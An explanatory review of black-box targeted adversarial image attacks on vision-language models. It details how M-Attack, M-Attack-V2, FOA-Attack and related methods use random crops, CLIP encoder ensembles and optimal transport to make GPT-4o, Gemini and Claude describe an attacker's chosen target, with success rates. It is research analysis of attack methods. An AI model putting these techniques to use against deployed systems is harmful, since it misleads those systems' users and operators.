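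After this training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a smaller collection, with two additional encoders as surrogates. They then tested 100 adversarial images on two commercial VLMs. AnyAttack succeeded on 31% of images with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini. The corresponding rates were 0% and 2% for AttackVLM, and at most 5% and 28% for SASD-WS, a classifier attack that Zhang's team had adapted.

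Two features of the test favoured AnyAttack. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a text and asked how relevant it was to the image, rather than asking for a description, and they counted "partially relevant" as a success. A model might accept a partial connection that it would never have mentioned unprompted. The additional surrogate encoders also made a large difference. In another test, which asked open models to judge whether a picture matched a description, AnyAttack scored 17.5% without them and 44.8% with them, while the older SASD-WS attack scored about 25%.

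### What went wrong in the failed attacks

Li and colleagues started by examining adversarial images that had failed to make commercial VLMs describe the target. The perturbations were almost uniformly distributed and contained no clear detail from the target. The models' responses either didn't reflect the perturbations at all or were vague descriptions that seemed to register something in the picture without identifying it. In their conference slides, they add a third symptom, an excessive reliance on "global similarity", which compares the embeddings of the two whole pictures.

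The vague answers show that a failed perturbation can still affect the victim model, weakening its original description without replacing it with another. Loss of image quality could have a similar effect, however, so vagueness alone does not prove that the model partly detected the target.

The uniform distribution also cannot be the cause in itself. Shuffling the pixels of a clear picture of a cake would leave the distribution of pixel values unchanged, but nobody would see a cake, so what matters is how the changes are arranged. AttackVLM also succeeded against UniDiffuser with perturbations that showed no sign of the target. The diagnosis is therefore most plausible for victim models that differ considerably from the surrogates. If the victim is similar, the attacker can rely on patterns that only those encoders respond to, but an unfamiliar victim may respond only to something closer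 to a real picture.

### One random crop at each step

M-Attack makes one main change to whole-image matching. At each step, it does the following:

1. It cuts a rectangle out of the current adversarial image, choosing the size, proportions and position at random within set limits, and enlarges the crop to the full image size.
2. It either keeps the target picture whole or takes a random crop from it too.
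3. It passes both pictures through three CLIP encoders and averages the three cosine similarities.
4. It computes the gradient of this average and takes an ordinary step within the budget.

It then draws a new crop and repeats the process. With T for the random crop of the adversarial image, T′ for the treatment of the target, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the encoders, each step is

new δ = Clip( old δ + α · sign( gradient of ⅓ · Σₖ cos( fₖ(T(x + δ)), fₖ(T′(t)) ) ) )

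M-Attack is the ordinary iterative attack with an ensemble and one random transformation. It uses no diffusion model, trained generator or search for flat regions. The classifier attack SU had already used cropping for targeted attacks. Li and colleagues' contribution was to combine crops with an ensemble of CLIP encoders and show how well the combination works on commercial VLMs.

Any two crops should overlap, but each should also contain something the other lacks. Without overlap, the steps could build unrelated fragments in different parts of the picture. If every crop covered the same area, the method would again match the whole image, or a fixed part of it. Large random crops almost always meet both conditions, and any two that each cover more than half of the picture must overlap.

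### How overlapping crops build detail

In whole-image matching, the encoder receives the same picture in the same position at every step. The perturbation can therefore depend on exactly where each pixel falls in the encoder's patch grid, and its effect can be spread over the entire picture, with no part resembling the target on its own. With random cropping, enlarging the crop moves the pixels to different patches and changes their scale, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment helps at one step and fails at the next. The encoder also receives only the crop, so the crop must resemble the target by itself.

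The shape of a recognisable object survives these changes much better. A dog's head, for example, still looks like one when it is somewhat larger or further to the left. Where crops overlap, many steps adjust the same pixels. Adjustments that work in many crops add up, while those that work in only one tend to cancel out.

Overlap also concentrates the changes near the center of the picture. Pixels outside the crop have a gradient of zero and do not change at that step, and pixels near the edge are outside it more often. On a strip of ten pixels, for example, a crop six pixels wide has five possible positions. The pixel at either end is inside the crop in only one of them, the next pixel in two, and the two middle pixels in all five. In a ten-by-ten picture, a six-by-six crop has 25 possible positions, five in each direction. A corner pixel is inside the crop in one of them, and a central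 pixel is inside it in all 25.

The perturbation therefore builds up more steadily towards the centre, where photographs usually have their main subject. This agrees with Li and colleagues' observation that M-Attack's changes gather in important regions and are smaller on average than those of earlier attacks. It also suggests that random cropping could explain the concentration more simply than an ability to find meaningful regions, since cropping would favour the centre even if the main subject were at the edge.

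*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) provides independent evidence that varied views produce recognisable shapes. It optimised pictures to match written descriptions in CLIP, and the shapes of Cambridge buildings became visible once it added random shifts of position and random noise. A related attack, which builds the perturbation at several resolutions, transferred to GPT-4, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3 and Bing's chatbot. In one example, a picture of a turtle was taken for a cannon. These are individual examples, not success rates, and the method used sentences as targets. But it got a similar result without M-Attack's crops, so the variety of views probably matters more than the cropping itself.

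### The comparison on 100 images

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack and four earlier attacks against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same 100 original images and targets. AttackVLM and AdvDiffVLM succeeded on at most 2% of the images against any model. The table gives the success rates of the other three attacks, using a judge-score threshold of 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
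|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

On GPT-4o and Gemini, M-Attack's lead over every earlier attack is far too large to be chance. Its success rate also exceeded 90% on GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o1. On Claude, M-Attack clearly beat SSA-CWA, but its lead over AnyAttack was only six images. The 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 21% to 39% for M-Attack and 16% to 32% for AnyAttack, so this test does not establish which of the two works better on Claude 3.5.

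Claude remained the most resistant of the three families in a later test. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that the original M-Attack succeeded on 8% of images against Claude 4.0, 83% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 98% against GPT-5.

The keyword matching rates show how much of the target the descriptions contained. These are the results for M-Attack:

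| Keywords matched | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| At least half | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All | 13% | 11% | 3% |

Because the judge's threshold is lenient, a 95% success rate on GPT-4o does not mean that the model described the target accurately for 95% of the images. It mentioned at least half of the keywords for only 54 of the 100 images. At least 13 images passed the judge even though the description matched less than a quarter of the keywords, which means none for a target with three keywords.

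The strictest measure has the opposite weakness, since a description that omits a single keyword fails even if it would satisfy an attacker. The middle row is probably the best single measure of how often the victim model's description included a substantial part of the target. By that measure, M-Attack succeeded on about half of the images against GPT-4o and Gemini, and on fewer than one in five against Claude.

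The low figures for the earlier attacks also depend on the test conditions. Guo and colleagues had reported 37% for AdvDiffVLM on GPT-4V, while Li and colleagues measured 2% on GPT-4o. Scoring is unlikely to explain the difference, because the judge's threshold is at least as lenient as requiring the target's main object. But the victim models and targets differed, and researchers who rerun a competing method may not get the best from it. SSA-CWA's 9% is also far below the 86% that Liu and colleagues reported on GPT-4o in scaling experiments with more encoders, simpler targets and a looser rule for success. The comparison therefore shows that M-Attack is much stronger than these attacks as Li and colleagues ran them, but not that an attack without cropping must fail.

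### Removing the crops or the ensemble

Li and colleagues tested the parts of M-Attack by removing them in turn. The attack became considerably weaker when they replaced the random crops with the whole image, and also when they kept the crops but used a single encoder as the surrogate. In their slides, they describe the benefit of random crops and multiple encoders as "more-than-additive": together, the two raise success by more than the sum of their separate gains.

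Results from earlier attacks roughly fit the same pattern. AttackVLM, which matches whole images on a single encoder, is close to M-Attack without its crops or ensemble, and it reached at most 2%. SSA-CWA uses an ensemble but no crops, and it reached 4% to 9%. The closest example of crops with a single encoder is SU, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to CLIP. It scored 0% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 11% to 12% on GPT-4o mini. These attacks differ from M-Attack in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues used different victim models and a different scoring rule. Still, no attack with only one of the two parts came near M-Attack's results on GPT-4o and Gemini.

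The two parts plausibly depend on each other because crops keep the perturbation from relying on exact positions, while the ensemble discourages details that only one encoder responds to. With a single encoder, crops can still produce such details, and without crops, the perturbation can become a fixed pattern that suits all three encoders. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoders' different patch sizes also contribute. Encoders with large patches respond more to whole objects and those with small patches to fine detail, so the perturbation has to supply both. However, the encoders also differ in size, and removing the whole ensemble cannot separate the effect of patch size from the effect of using several models.

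Two parts of an attack can also raise the success rate by more than the sum of their separate gains when their effects on the victim simply add up. Suppose a victim describes the target once the target's influence passes 7 on some scale. The basic attack produces an influence of 2, and crops and the ensemble each add 3. Adding either one gives 5, which fails, but adding both gives 8, which succeeds. The removal experiments show that M-Attack needs both parts, but not whether one makes the other more effective.

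Li and colleagues also tried other image transformations, with and without local matching, and attribute the gain to matching parts of the picture. The number of gradients does not explain the gain, because M-Attack uses one crop per step and so computes no more gradients than whole-image matching does in the same number of steps. This comparison is therefore cleaner than many between classifier attacks, where a method such as SSA averages many gradients at each step.

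### The best match on the surrogates transferred worst

Li and colleagues tried matching the whole adversarial image with the whole target, and also using crops of one or both. Whole-image matching reached the highest cosine similarity on the surrogate models but had the lowest success rate on the victim models.

Whole-image matching did best on the surrogates but not on the victim models. The attacker wants to change the victim's description, and raising similarity on the surrogates is only a substitute for that goal. A higher similarity score may mean that the image carries more of the target's content, but it may also mean that the attack better exploits the surrogates' peculiarities, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

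A simple model shows how the order can reverse. Suppose the attacker splits a limited amount of change between a peculiarity of the surrogate (share q) and a visible feature of the target (share o), so that q + o = 1. On the whole image, the surrogate's similarity is 3q + 2o. The victim lacks the peculiarity, so its similarity is 2o. Whole-image matching maximizes the surrogate's similarity by setting q = 1, which gives 3 on the surrogate and 0 on the victim.

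Now suppose that the peculiarity depends on exact position and works in only a third of random crops, while the visible feature works in all of them. The average similarity over the crops is q + 2o, so the attack puts everything into the visible feature. On the whole picture, the surrogate's similarity falls from 3 to 2, but the victim's rises from 0 to 2 because cropping has stopped the attack from relying on the peculiarity.

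Zhao and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, since aiming at the sentence gave higher similarity on the surrogate but weaker transfer. Older results on classifiers also fit, because an attack of many small steps fooled its surrogate almost every time but transferred less well than a single large step. Together, these results make overfitting a convincing explanation. Part of the difference in similarity is to be expected, though, because whole-image matching solves the same problem at every step, while the versions that use crops face a new one each time.

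Similarity to the target on the surrogate models is therefore a poor way for an attacker to choose between methods. It could still be useful within one method, since an image whose similarity to the target has barely increased on any surrogate is unlikely to resemble the target on the victim model.

### Does optimal transport explain the advantage?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for local matching. It uses optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. They represent each picture in two ways, either by a single embedding of the whole or by a collection of embeddings, one for each crop. For whole pictures, the cost of the match is the distance c between the two embeddings, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For collections, it is

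W = the lowest value of Σ γᵢⱼ · c(sᵢ, tⱼ)

where sᵢ and tⱼ are the embeddings of source crop i and target crop j, and γᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that goes from one to the other. Every crop's weight has to go somewhere. The proposition states that, under certain conditions, the local cost W is no higher than the cost of matching the whole pictures. Li and colleagues give a sketch of a proof. Its central idea is that a collection of crops offers many possible pairings, whereas two whole pictures offer only one.

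For example, suppose two pictures are 0.4 apart when compared whole, and each has two crops. The first crops are 0.2 apart, the second crops are also 0.2 apart, and either mixed pair is 0.9 apart. The best pairing matches first with first and second with second, for an average distance of 0.2, so local matching gives a smaller distance than comparing the whole pictures.

But having more pairings does not guarantee a smaller distance. Suppose the source crops have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), both target crops have (0.71, 0.71), and the embedding of a whole picture points in the average direction of its crops. The embeddings of the two whole pictures then point the same way, so the distance between them is 0. Each source crop is at 45 degrees to each target crop, so local matching gives a larger distance, about 0.29, however the crops are paired.

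This is not an isolated exception. If the embedding of a whole picture is exactly the average of its crops' embeddings and c is the squared distance, the whole-picture cost can never exceed the local cost:

‖ Σ γᵢⱼ · (sᵢ − tⱼ) ‖² ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ · ‖sᵢ − tⱼ‖²

The left side is the squared distance between the two averages, and the right side is the cost of any pairing, including the best one. In that setting, the inequality is the reverse of the one in the proposition. Real encoders do not simply average crops, so either order is possible. The proposition therefore depends on its conditions, and measurements are needed to check whether they hold for CLIP encoders and ordinary photographs.

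M-Attack draws a random crop from each picture and matches the two, without searching for the best pairing. In the first example, random pairing averages (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.55, which is worse than the 0.4 for the whole pictures, although the best pairing gives 0.2. In the version that keeps the target whole, every source crop has the same partner, so there is no pairing to choose. This version lacks the flexibility in the proposition, but Li and colleagues treat it as local matching too.

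Even if the proposition held for every pair of pictures, it would concern only the cost on the surrogates. Li and colleagues' experiment showed that the closest match on the surrogates transferred worst, so a lower cost there is not evidence of better transfer. The NeurIPS abstract describes their work as "a tight analysis" of the connection between optimisation and semantics, but the appendix supports a weaker claim, that matching parts allows more pairings and may sometimes lower the cost. A theorem that explained success on GPT-4o would need a term for how the victim model responds, like the gradient alignment in Demontis and colleagues' formula.

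## M-Attack-V2 and the instability of crop gradients

M-Attack uses one random crop per step and relies on the updates from hundreds of steps adding up. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* found that the cosine between the gradients of consecutive crops was almost zero, even on the pixels they shared. This is unexpected because the crops are large, and two crops that share most of their pixels should push those pixels in roughly the same direction. M-Attack-V2, from the group behind M-Attack, is an attempt to make the gradients agree.

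The researchers also held the image fixed and varied the overlap between pairs of crops, measured as the area both crops cover divided by the area at least one covers. The cosine, averaged over 200 runs, fell below 0.1 once the overlap was under 0.8. Sliding a 200-pixel-wide crop just 23 pixels sideways is enough to reduce the overlap to 0.79, because the old and new positions share 177 of the 223 pixel columns they cover.

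Gradients with a cosine similarity near zero can still be useful, as they were between the classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested, and M-Attack works well on several models despite its unstable gradients. But when the gradients at successive steps barely align, each step undoes much of the previous one.

### Moving the view and moving the goal

The researchers give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that a transformer encoder cuts its input into patches on a fixed grid. With a patch size of 32, a pixel in column 30 belongs to the first patch. If the crop shifts by four pixels, that pixel moves to column 34, in the second patch, where the encoder multiplies it by different weights and combines it with different neighbours. The shift changes every patch in this way, and the changes spread through the network because each patch's influence on the others depends on what it contains.

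A few pixels also have very large gradients, so moving or losing those pixels is enough to destroy the agreement between crops. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gradient pattern instead stayed much the same between heavily overlapping crops. This supports the explanation, although the comparison uses only example images and one convolutional network.

The second reason is that M-Attack treats the adversarial image and the target alike, although they play different roles. Cropping the adversarial image changes the view through which the attack works, while cropping the target changes the embedding that the attack is trying to reach. M-Attack alternates between leaving the target whole and cropping it heavily, so this embedding can change abruptly from step to step. If the target shows a child eating cake, for example, one step may use the whole scene and the next a crop that is mostly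 tablecloth.

### Averaging over several crops

The first remedy, multi-crop alignment, draws K crops of the adversarial image at each step and averages their gradients. The main experiments use ten. Let σ² be the variance of a single crop's gradient around the mean over all possible crops, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two crops. The researchers give the bound

variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · r · σ²

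Averaging over ten crops reduces the variance to 0.10 of its single-crop value if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 if their average correlation is 0.2. At that correlation, even 100 crops would reduce it only to 0.21, because the errors that crops share do not average out.

The researchers assume that r is not zero, since all the crops come from the same picture. But the theorem measures each error from the mean gradient for that picture, so the mean already includes whatever the crops have in common. Independently drawn crops then have uncorrelated errors, and 0.10 is the right figure. The errors could be correlated if all the crops shared some other random choice, but the published algorithm redraws even the target's random changes for each crop.

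A simple calculation fits the measurements. If each crop's gradient is a common part plus an independent error, and the cosine between two single-crop gradients is c, then the cosine between two averages of K crops is about

K · c / (1 + (K − 1) · c)

The M-Attack-V2 paper reports that the similarity between consecutive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2. A single-crop cosine of 0.024, which would look close to zero on a graph, gives 0.24 / 1.22 = 0.20 for ten crops.

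With 100 crops, the same formula gives 0.71, so the steps should agree far better. In the experiments, however, the attack converged only slightly faster with 100 crops than with ten, and success on the victim models peaked at around 10 to 20 crops. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely. M-Attack's tests had already shown that the best match on the surrogates can transfer worst, so a steadier gradient does not necessarily improve transfer.

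### Steadier targets

Auxiliary target alignment, the second remedy, replaces heavy cropping of the target with a few similar pictures. The attack searches a public photograph collection for the images whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. It then aims at both the target and these auxiliary images, giving the auxiliary images less weight and transforming all of them only mildly at each step. For the child with the cake, the auxiliary images might show other children at other parties. These vary the goal but keep its subject, whereas a heavy crop of the target might show only the tablecloth. Giving the auxiliary images more weight adds variety, but the victim model's descriptions may then lose details of the original target.

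A second theorem compares how far the two methods let the goal drift from the target's embedding. It assumes that the encoder never changes its output by more than L times the change in its input. If M-Attack's cropping changes the target by α on average, then

average drift in M-Attack ≤ L · α

For an auxiliary image at an average distance d from the target's embedding, with milder changes of size α′,

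average drift in M-Attack-V2 ≤ L · α′ + d

With L = 2, α = 0.5, α′ = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the upper limits on drift are 1.0 and 0.5. If the nearest available pictures are less similar and d is 0.9, the second limit rises to 1.1, which is above the first. Even when the second limit is smaller, this doesn't prove that the actual drift is smaller. The theorem gives a reason for the choice of auxiliary images, but it doesn't establish that they help.

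### Momentum across crops and a fourth surrogate

The third remedy is momentum, which attacks on classifiers have used since 2017. M-Attack-V2 calls it patch momentum because it keeps applying gradients from earlier crops, with a weight that shrinks at each step. Pixels in the corners therefore continue to be updated, even though they are outside most crops and rarely get a new gradient. If the attack retains 80% of the running total at each step, a gradient still has a third of its weight after five steps (0.8⁵ = 0.33). M-Attack-V2 also divides each pixel value's total by the typical size of its recent gradients, as the optimiser Adam does, so that the spikes do not dominate.

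The fourth remedy is a better choice of surrogates from a pool of CLIP encoders, BLIP-2's encoder and three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. M-Attack-V2 attacked each encoder alone and measured how close the resulting image came to the target in the others. Transfer between patch sizes was often weak. An attack on one CLIP encoder with a patch size of 16 reached a similarity of 0.53 on the other encoder with that patch size, but averaged 0.32 on encoders with patch sizes of 14 and 32.

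Patch size does not explain all of that difference. The group with a patch size of 14 includes the DINOv2 encoders, which were also trained differently from CLIP. The same attack reached 0.44 and 0.43 on the two CLIP encoders in that group.

The researchers then ran the attack with pairs of surrogates that shared a patch size. The table gives success rates on commercial models at a judge-score threshold of 0.3, with the final set of four surrogates in the last row.

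| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2, patch size 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP, patch size 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP, patch size 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP, patch size 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Final four | 99% | 67% | 97% |

The pair of encoders with large patches was the weakest against GPT-4o and Gemini but the only effective pair against Claude 3.7. The final set keeps M-Attack's three encoders and adds a second CLIP encoder with a patch size of 32, trained on a different dataset. This set does nearly as well as the best pair against Claude and better than every pair against GPT-4o and Gemini.

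The researchers chose this set of surrogates by comparing several candidates on the same three commercial models. They therefore used those models' answers to choose the surrogates, although computing each image needed no queries to them. The success rates on those models may be somewhat too high as a result, and results on models released later are a fairer test of transfer.

### Results on commercial models

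The main comparison in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* uses 100 images and three commercial models. The table gives success rates at a judge-score threshold of 0.3.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |

Except on GPT-5, where M-Attack left almost no room for improvement, the gains are too large to be chance. The descriptions also contained more of the target. The share that matched at least half of the keywords rose from 65% to 79% on GPT-5, from 57% to 72% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 3% to 17% on Claude 4.0. Even the improved attack therefore seldom got much of the target into Claude 4.0's descriptions.

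M-Attack-V2 uses more of the permitted budget than M-Attack. The average change per pixel value grew from about 3.0% to 3.8% of the range, which the researchers attribute to steps that no longer cancel each other. Larger changes alone do not explain the gains, because with a budget of 8 and an average change of 2.3%, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 93% of images against GPT-4o, close to M-Attack's 95% with the full budget of 16.

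The advantage also extended to pictures unlike everyday photographs. When the originals were chest X-rays, success on Claude 3.7 rose from 31% to 83%, higher than the 67% for ordinary photographs, possibly because an X-ray contains less recognisable content to compete with the target. The targets that worked against all the victims tended to be uncluttered pictures with a central subject, which is consistent with random crops concentrating the changes near the middle of the image.

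The improvement held in a larger test on 1,000 images, where success at the same threshold rose from 87% to 98% on GPT-4o, from 71% to 92% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 29% to 63% on Claude 3.7.

### Which remedy matters most

To compare the remedies, the researchers switched them off one or two at a time but kept the four surrogates throughout. The table gives the results, with M-Attack's added for comparison. "Keywords" is the share of images for which the description matched at least half of the keywords. With 100 images, most of the differences between the versions of M-Attack-V2 are small enough to be due to chance.

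| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, keywords | Claude 3.7, success | Claude 3.7, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 72% | 67% | 32% |
| One crop per step | 92% | 70% | 66% | 35% |
| No auxiliary images | 93% | 68% | 62% | 22% |
| Neither | 93% | 62% | 62% | 31% |
| No momentum | 96% | 71% | 66% | 32% |
| M-Attack | 83% | 57% | 37% | 21% |

Crop averaging and auxiliary images account for little of M-Attack-V2's rise in success, although the M-Attack-V2 paper concludes that they are the main mechanisms for reducing variance. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2's success rate was 30 points higher than M-Attack's, and 25 of those points remained with both removed. On Gemini, 10 of the 14 points remained.

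The added surrogate probably accounts for most of the improvement on Claude. It has a patch size of 32, and the tests with pairs had shown that only encoders with that patch size worked well against Claude 3.7. Success also depends on how the attack takes its steps. When the researchers replaced the Adam-style steps with plain sign steps, success on Claude fell from 67% to 46%, and adding momentum to the sign steps raised it to 57%.

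Testing the method without one remedy can also understate that remedy's value if another has a similar effect. Momentum averages gradients over successive steps, much as crop averaging does within one step, so either may partly compensate for the other's absence. The table includes no version with both removed.

Tests by other groups suggest a larger benefit from crop averaging. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared the attacks on 1,000 image pairs, using the same momentum method for each and switching off M-Attack-V2's auxiliary images. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge score was above 0.5. M-Attack-V2 still raised success from 23% to 38% on GPT-5.4, from 49% to 65% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 27% to 48% on Gemini 3 Flash.

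Yuan and colleagues also gave both attacks the same single surrogate, which removes any advantage from the fourth encoder. On those three models, M-Attack succeeded 2%, 1% and 2% of the time, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded 7%, 13% and 7% of the time. Both attacks also used the same momentum and no auxiliary images, so the main remaining difference is crop averaging, although M-Attack-V2 also changes the target more mildly. The benefit is real, at least on Claude, but small compared with what an ensemble adds to either attack.

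M-Attack-V2's overall improvement over M-Attack is well established. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack-V2 had a higher success rate on all 24 VLMs they tested, also with a threshold of 0.5. On ten recent commercial models, the average rose from 36.2% to 65.5%.

It is less clear whether M-Attack-V2 also produces more exact descriptions. In the group's test on 1,000 images, it raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 61% to 87% at a threshold of 0.5, but only from 40% to 42% at 0.6. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* found a larger benefit at strict thresholds.

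In that 2026 comparison across six commercial models, the average success rate at a threshold of 0.8 rose from 10% with M-Attack to 19% with M-Attack-V2.

### The cost of more crops

A backward pass through an encoder takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, M-Attack uses about three units per encoder at each step. For each of K crops, M-Attack-V2 repeats this and adds a forward pass for each of P auxiliary images, for a total of K · (3 + P) units. With ten crops and two auxiliary images, that is 50 units, almost 17 times as many, before counting the fourth encoder.

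The group reports that M-Attack-V2 takes 24.1 seconds per image with two crops, about 9% longer than M-Attack's 22.0, but the main results use ten crops. Nie and colleagues timed the ten-crop version at about 283 seconds on the same type of graphics card. The two measurements may differ in how many images ran at once, but the ten-crop version is clearly many times slower than M-Attack. SSA-CWA was slower still, at 546 seconds in the group's timings.

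With two crops, M-Attack-V2 improved on M-Attack by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 on GPT-4o. M-Attack scored 37% on Claude, so the 13-point gain implies a score of 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% measured with a single crop in the removal tests. The share of descriptions that matched at least a quarter of the keywords was almost the same in both cases, at 51% and 52%. The judge score probably varies more between runs than the keyword measure.

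The extra computation also affects the comparison with M-Attack, because M-Attack-V2 processes ten times as many crops in the same number of steps. The researchers found that M-Attack was still improving when M-Attack-V2 had nearly reached its best results, and that M-Attack needed about two-thirds more steps to reach its own best. Some of M-Attack's deficit in the main table may therefore come from stopping it early.

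## FOA-Attack, MPCAttack and O-Attack, which match more of the surrogate's features

M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 reduce each picture or crop to a single vector. A transformer encoder has a vector for every patch, plus a CLS token that gathers information from all the patches and, after the last layer, becomes the embedding of the whole picture. Neither attack matches the patch vectors, although the language model in a VLM usually receives these as its input. Two pictures with similar embeddings can therefore still give the language model quite different inputs. Later attacks try to reduce this difference by matching patch vectors, features from earlier layers, or the features of encoders trained in other ways.

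### FOA-Attack and the patch vectors

FOA-Attack appeared in 2025 and uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack. Its creators describe and extend it in a later paper, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. For each picture, the attack sorts the patch vectors of the last layer into groups of similar ones and keeps the average of each group. It then pairs the groups of the adversarial image with those of the target by optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest overall matching:

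loss = 1 − cos(g, g′) + λ · Σ γᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(cᵢ, c′ⱼ))

Here g and g′ are the embeddings of the two whole pictures, cᵢ and c′ⱼ are their group averages, γᵢⱼ is the weight from group i to group j, and λ sets the importance of the patches. The weights from each group must add up to the same total.

Suppose the target has two groups, a cake and a wall. One group in the adversarial image is 0.2 from the cake and 0.7 from the wall, and the other is 0.6 from the cake and 0.8 from the wall. Matching them in that order gives an average distance of (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, and the other way round gives 0.65. Transport picks the matching with the smaller average, but this pulls the second group towards a wall it barely resembles. The extended attack, IAU-FOA, lets badly matched groups have less weight. If the second group had only a quarter of the weight, the weighted average would be 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25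 × 0.8 = 0.35, and the attack would work mostly on the cake.

IAU-FOA also computes the gradient on several copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, and adjusts the weight of each surrogate as its similarity to the target changes. Jia and colleagues removed or replaced these and other parts one at a time, testing on 100 images and six commercial models. The full attack had an average success rate of 86%. The rate fell to 69% without patch matching, 81% with ordinary transport, 80% with equal surrogate weights, and 68% without the varied copies. Having varied copies seems to matter more than how they are varied, since replacing them with the same number of copies made by Admix, a method from classifier attacks, still gave 82%.

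Those tests are of the extended attack, which uses five surrogates. The original FOA-Attack improved on M-Attack by only five to eight points in comparisons by four groups. Patch vectors may hold more detail that is specific to one encoder. If so, matching them would help more once varied copies and additional surrogates have filtered out some of that detail.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a small step guided by transport helps more on the victim than a step that pairs every group equally with every other. One condition is that the victim's gradients point towards matching the correct pairs and away from matching the wrong ones. This condition already assumes a large part of what transfer means, so the theorem explains why transport could help but not why a commercial model would meet it.

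### MPCAttack and surrogates with other training

CLIP encoders all learn by matching pictures to captions, so a perturbation optimised on them may depend on what that training emphasises. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPCAttack, which adds two encoders to the usual three: DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without captions, and an encoder from InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. InternVL3-1B also generates descriptions of the original and target pictures. CLIP's text encoder turns these descriptions into embeddings, which the attack blends with the picture embeddings.

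For each picture, the attack scales the features from the three kinds of encoder to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. Let s be the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of the adversarial image and the target, and s₀ the similarity between those of the adversarial image and the original. Apart from a factor that balances the two, the loss is

−log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(s₀/τ)) ]

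where τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. It falls when the image moves towards the target or away from the original. M-Attack has no term of the second kind.

Joining the vectors seems to change less than Li, Xu and colleagues suggest. They present it as a way to optimise the surrogates together, where earlier attacks treated them separately. But each part has length 1, so the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the three separate cosines. Similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, give 0.4 either way, and M-Attack already averaged its similarities. The new elements are the push away from the original, the use of text, and the surrogates themselves.

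In their targeted tests on four commercial models, MPCAttack succeeded on 63% of images on average, against 48% for FOA-Attack and 44% for M-Attack. Both earlier attacks normally use only CLIP encoders, so MPCAttack's lead could come from its surrogates, its objective or both.

### FRA-Attack and two uses of frequency

Yuan and colleagues kept the three CLIP encoders but changed which features the attack matches. They argue that averages of patch vectors mostly repeat what the whole-picture embedding already contains. Their attack, FRA-Attack, applies the discrete cosine transform, which SSA used on pixels, to the sequence of patch vectors. This separates what the patches share from how they differ. FRA-Attack matches the shared part through the whole-picture embedding and uses optimal transport to match the strongest of the components that change quickly from patch to patch.

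It also filters the gradient before each step:

new gradient = IDCT( (1 − d)^p · DCT(gradient) )

Here d runs from 0 at the lowest frequency in the picture to 1 at the highest, and p sets the strength of the filter. The filter is meant to remove fine pixel patterns that only the surrogate responds to.

Favouring high frequencies in one place and low ones in the other is consistent because the two frequencies are on different scales. With patches 16 pixels wide, a feature that alternates from each patch to the next completes only seven cycles across a 224-pixel picture. That corresponds to d = 0.04, so a filter with p = 1 keeps 96% of it. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has d = 0.70, and the filter keeps 30%. One weakness is that the transform treats the patches as one long line. Vertically adjacent patches are a whole row apart in that line, so the frequencies only partly describe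 the layout of the picture.

In the removal tests, which used 1,000 images and three commercial models, the full FRA-Attack had an average success rate of 57%. The rate was 55% without the gradient filter and 54% without the frequency matching. FOA-Attack reached 37%, so removing either part alone left most of FRA-Attack's lead intact. The tests did not include a version without both parts, which would show how much the rest of the procedure contributes. On Gemini 3 Flash, success was slightly higher without the filter, though Yuan and colleagues describe the filter's effect there as a marginal gain.

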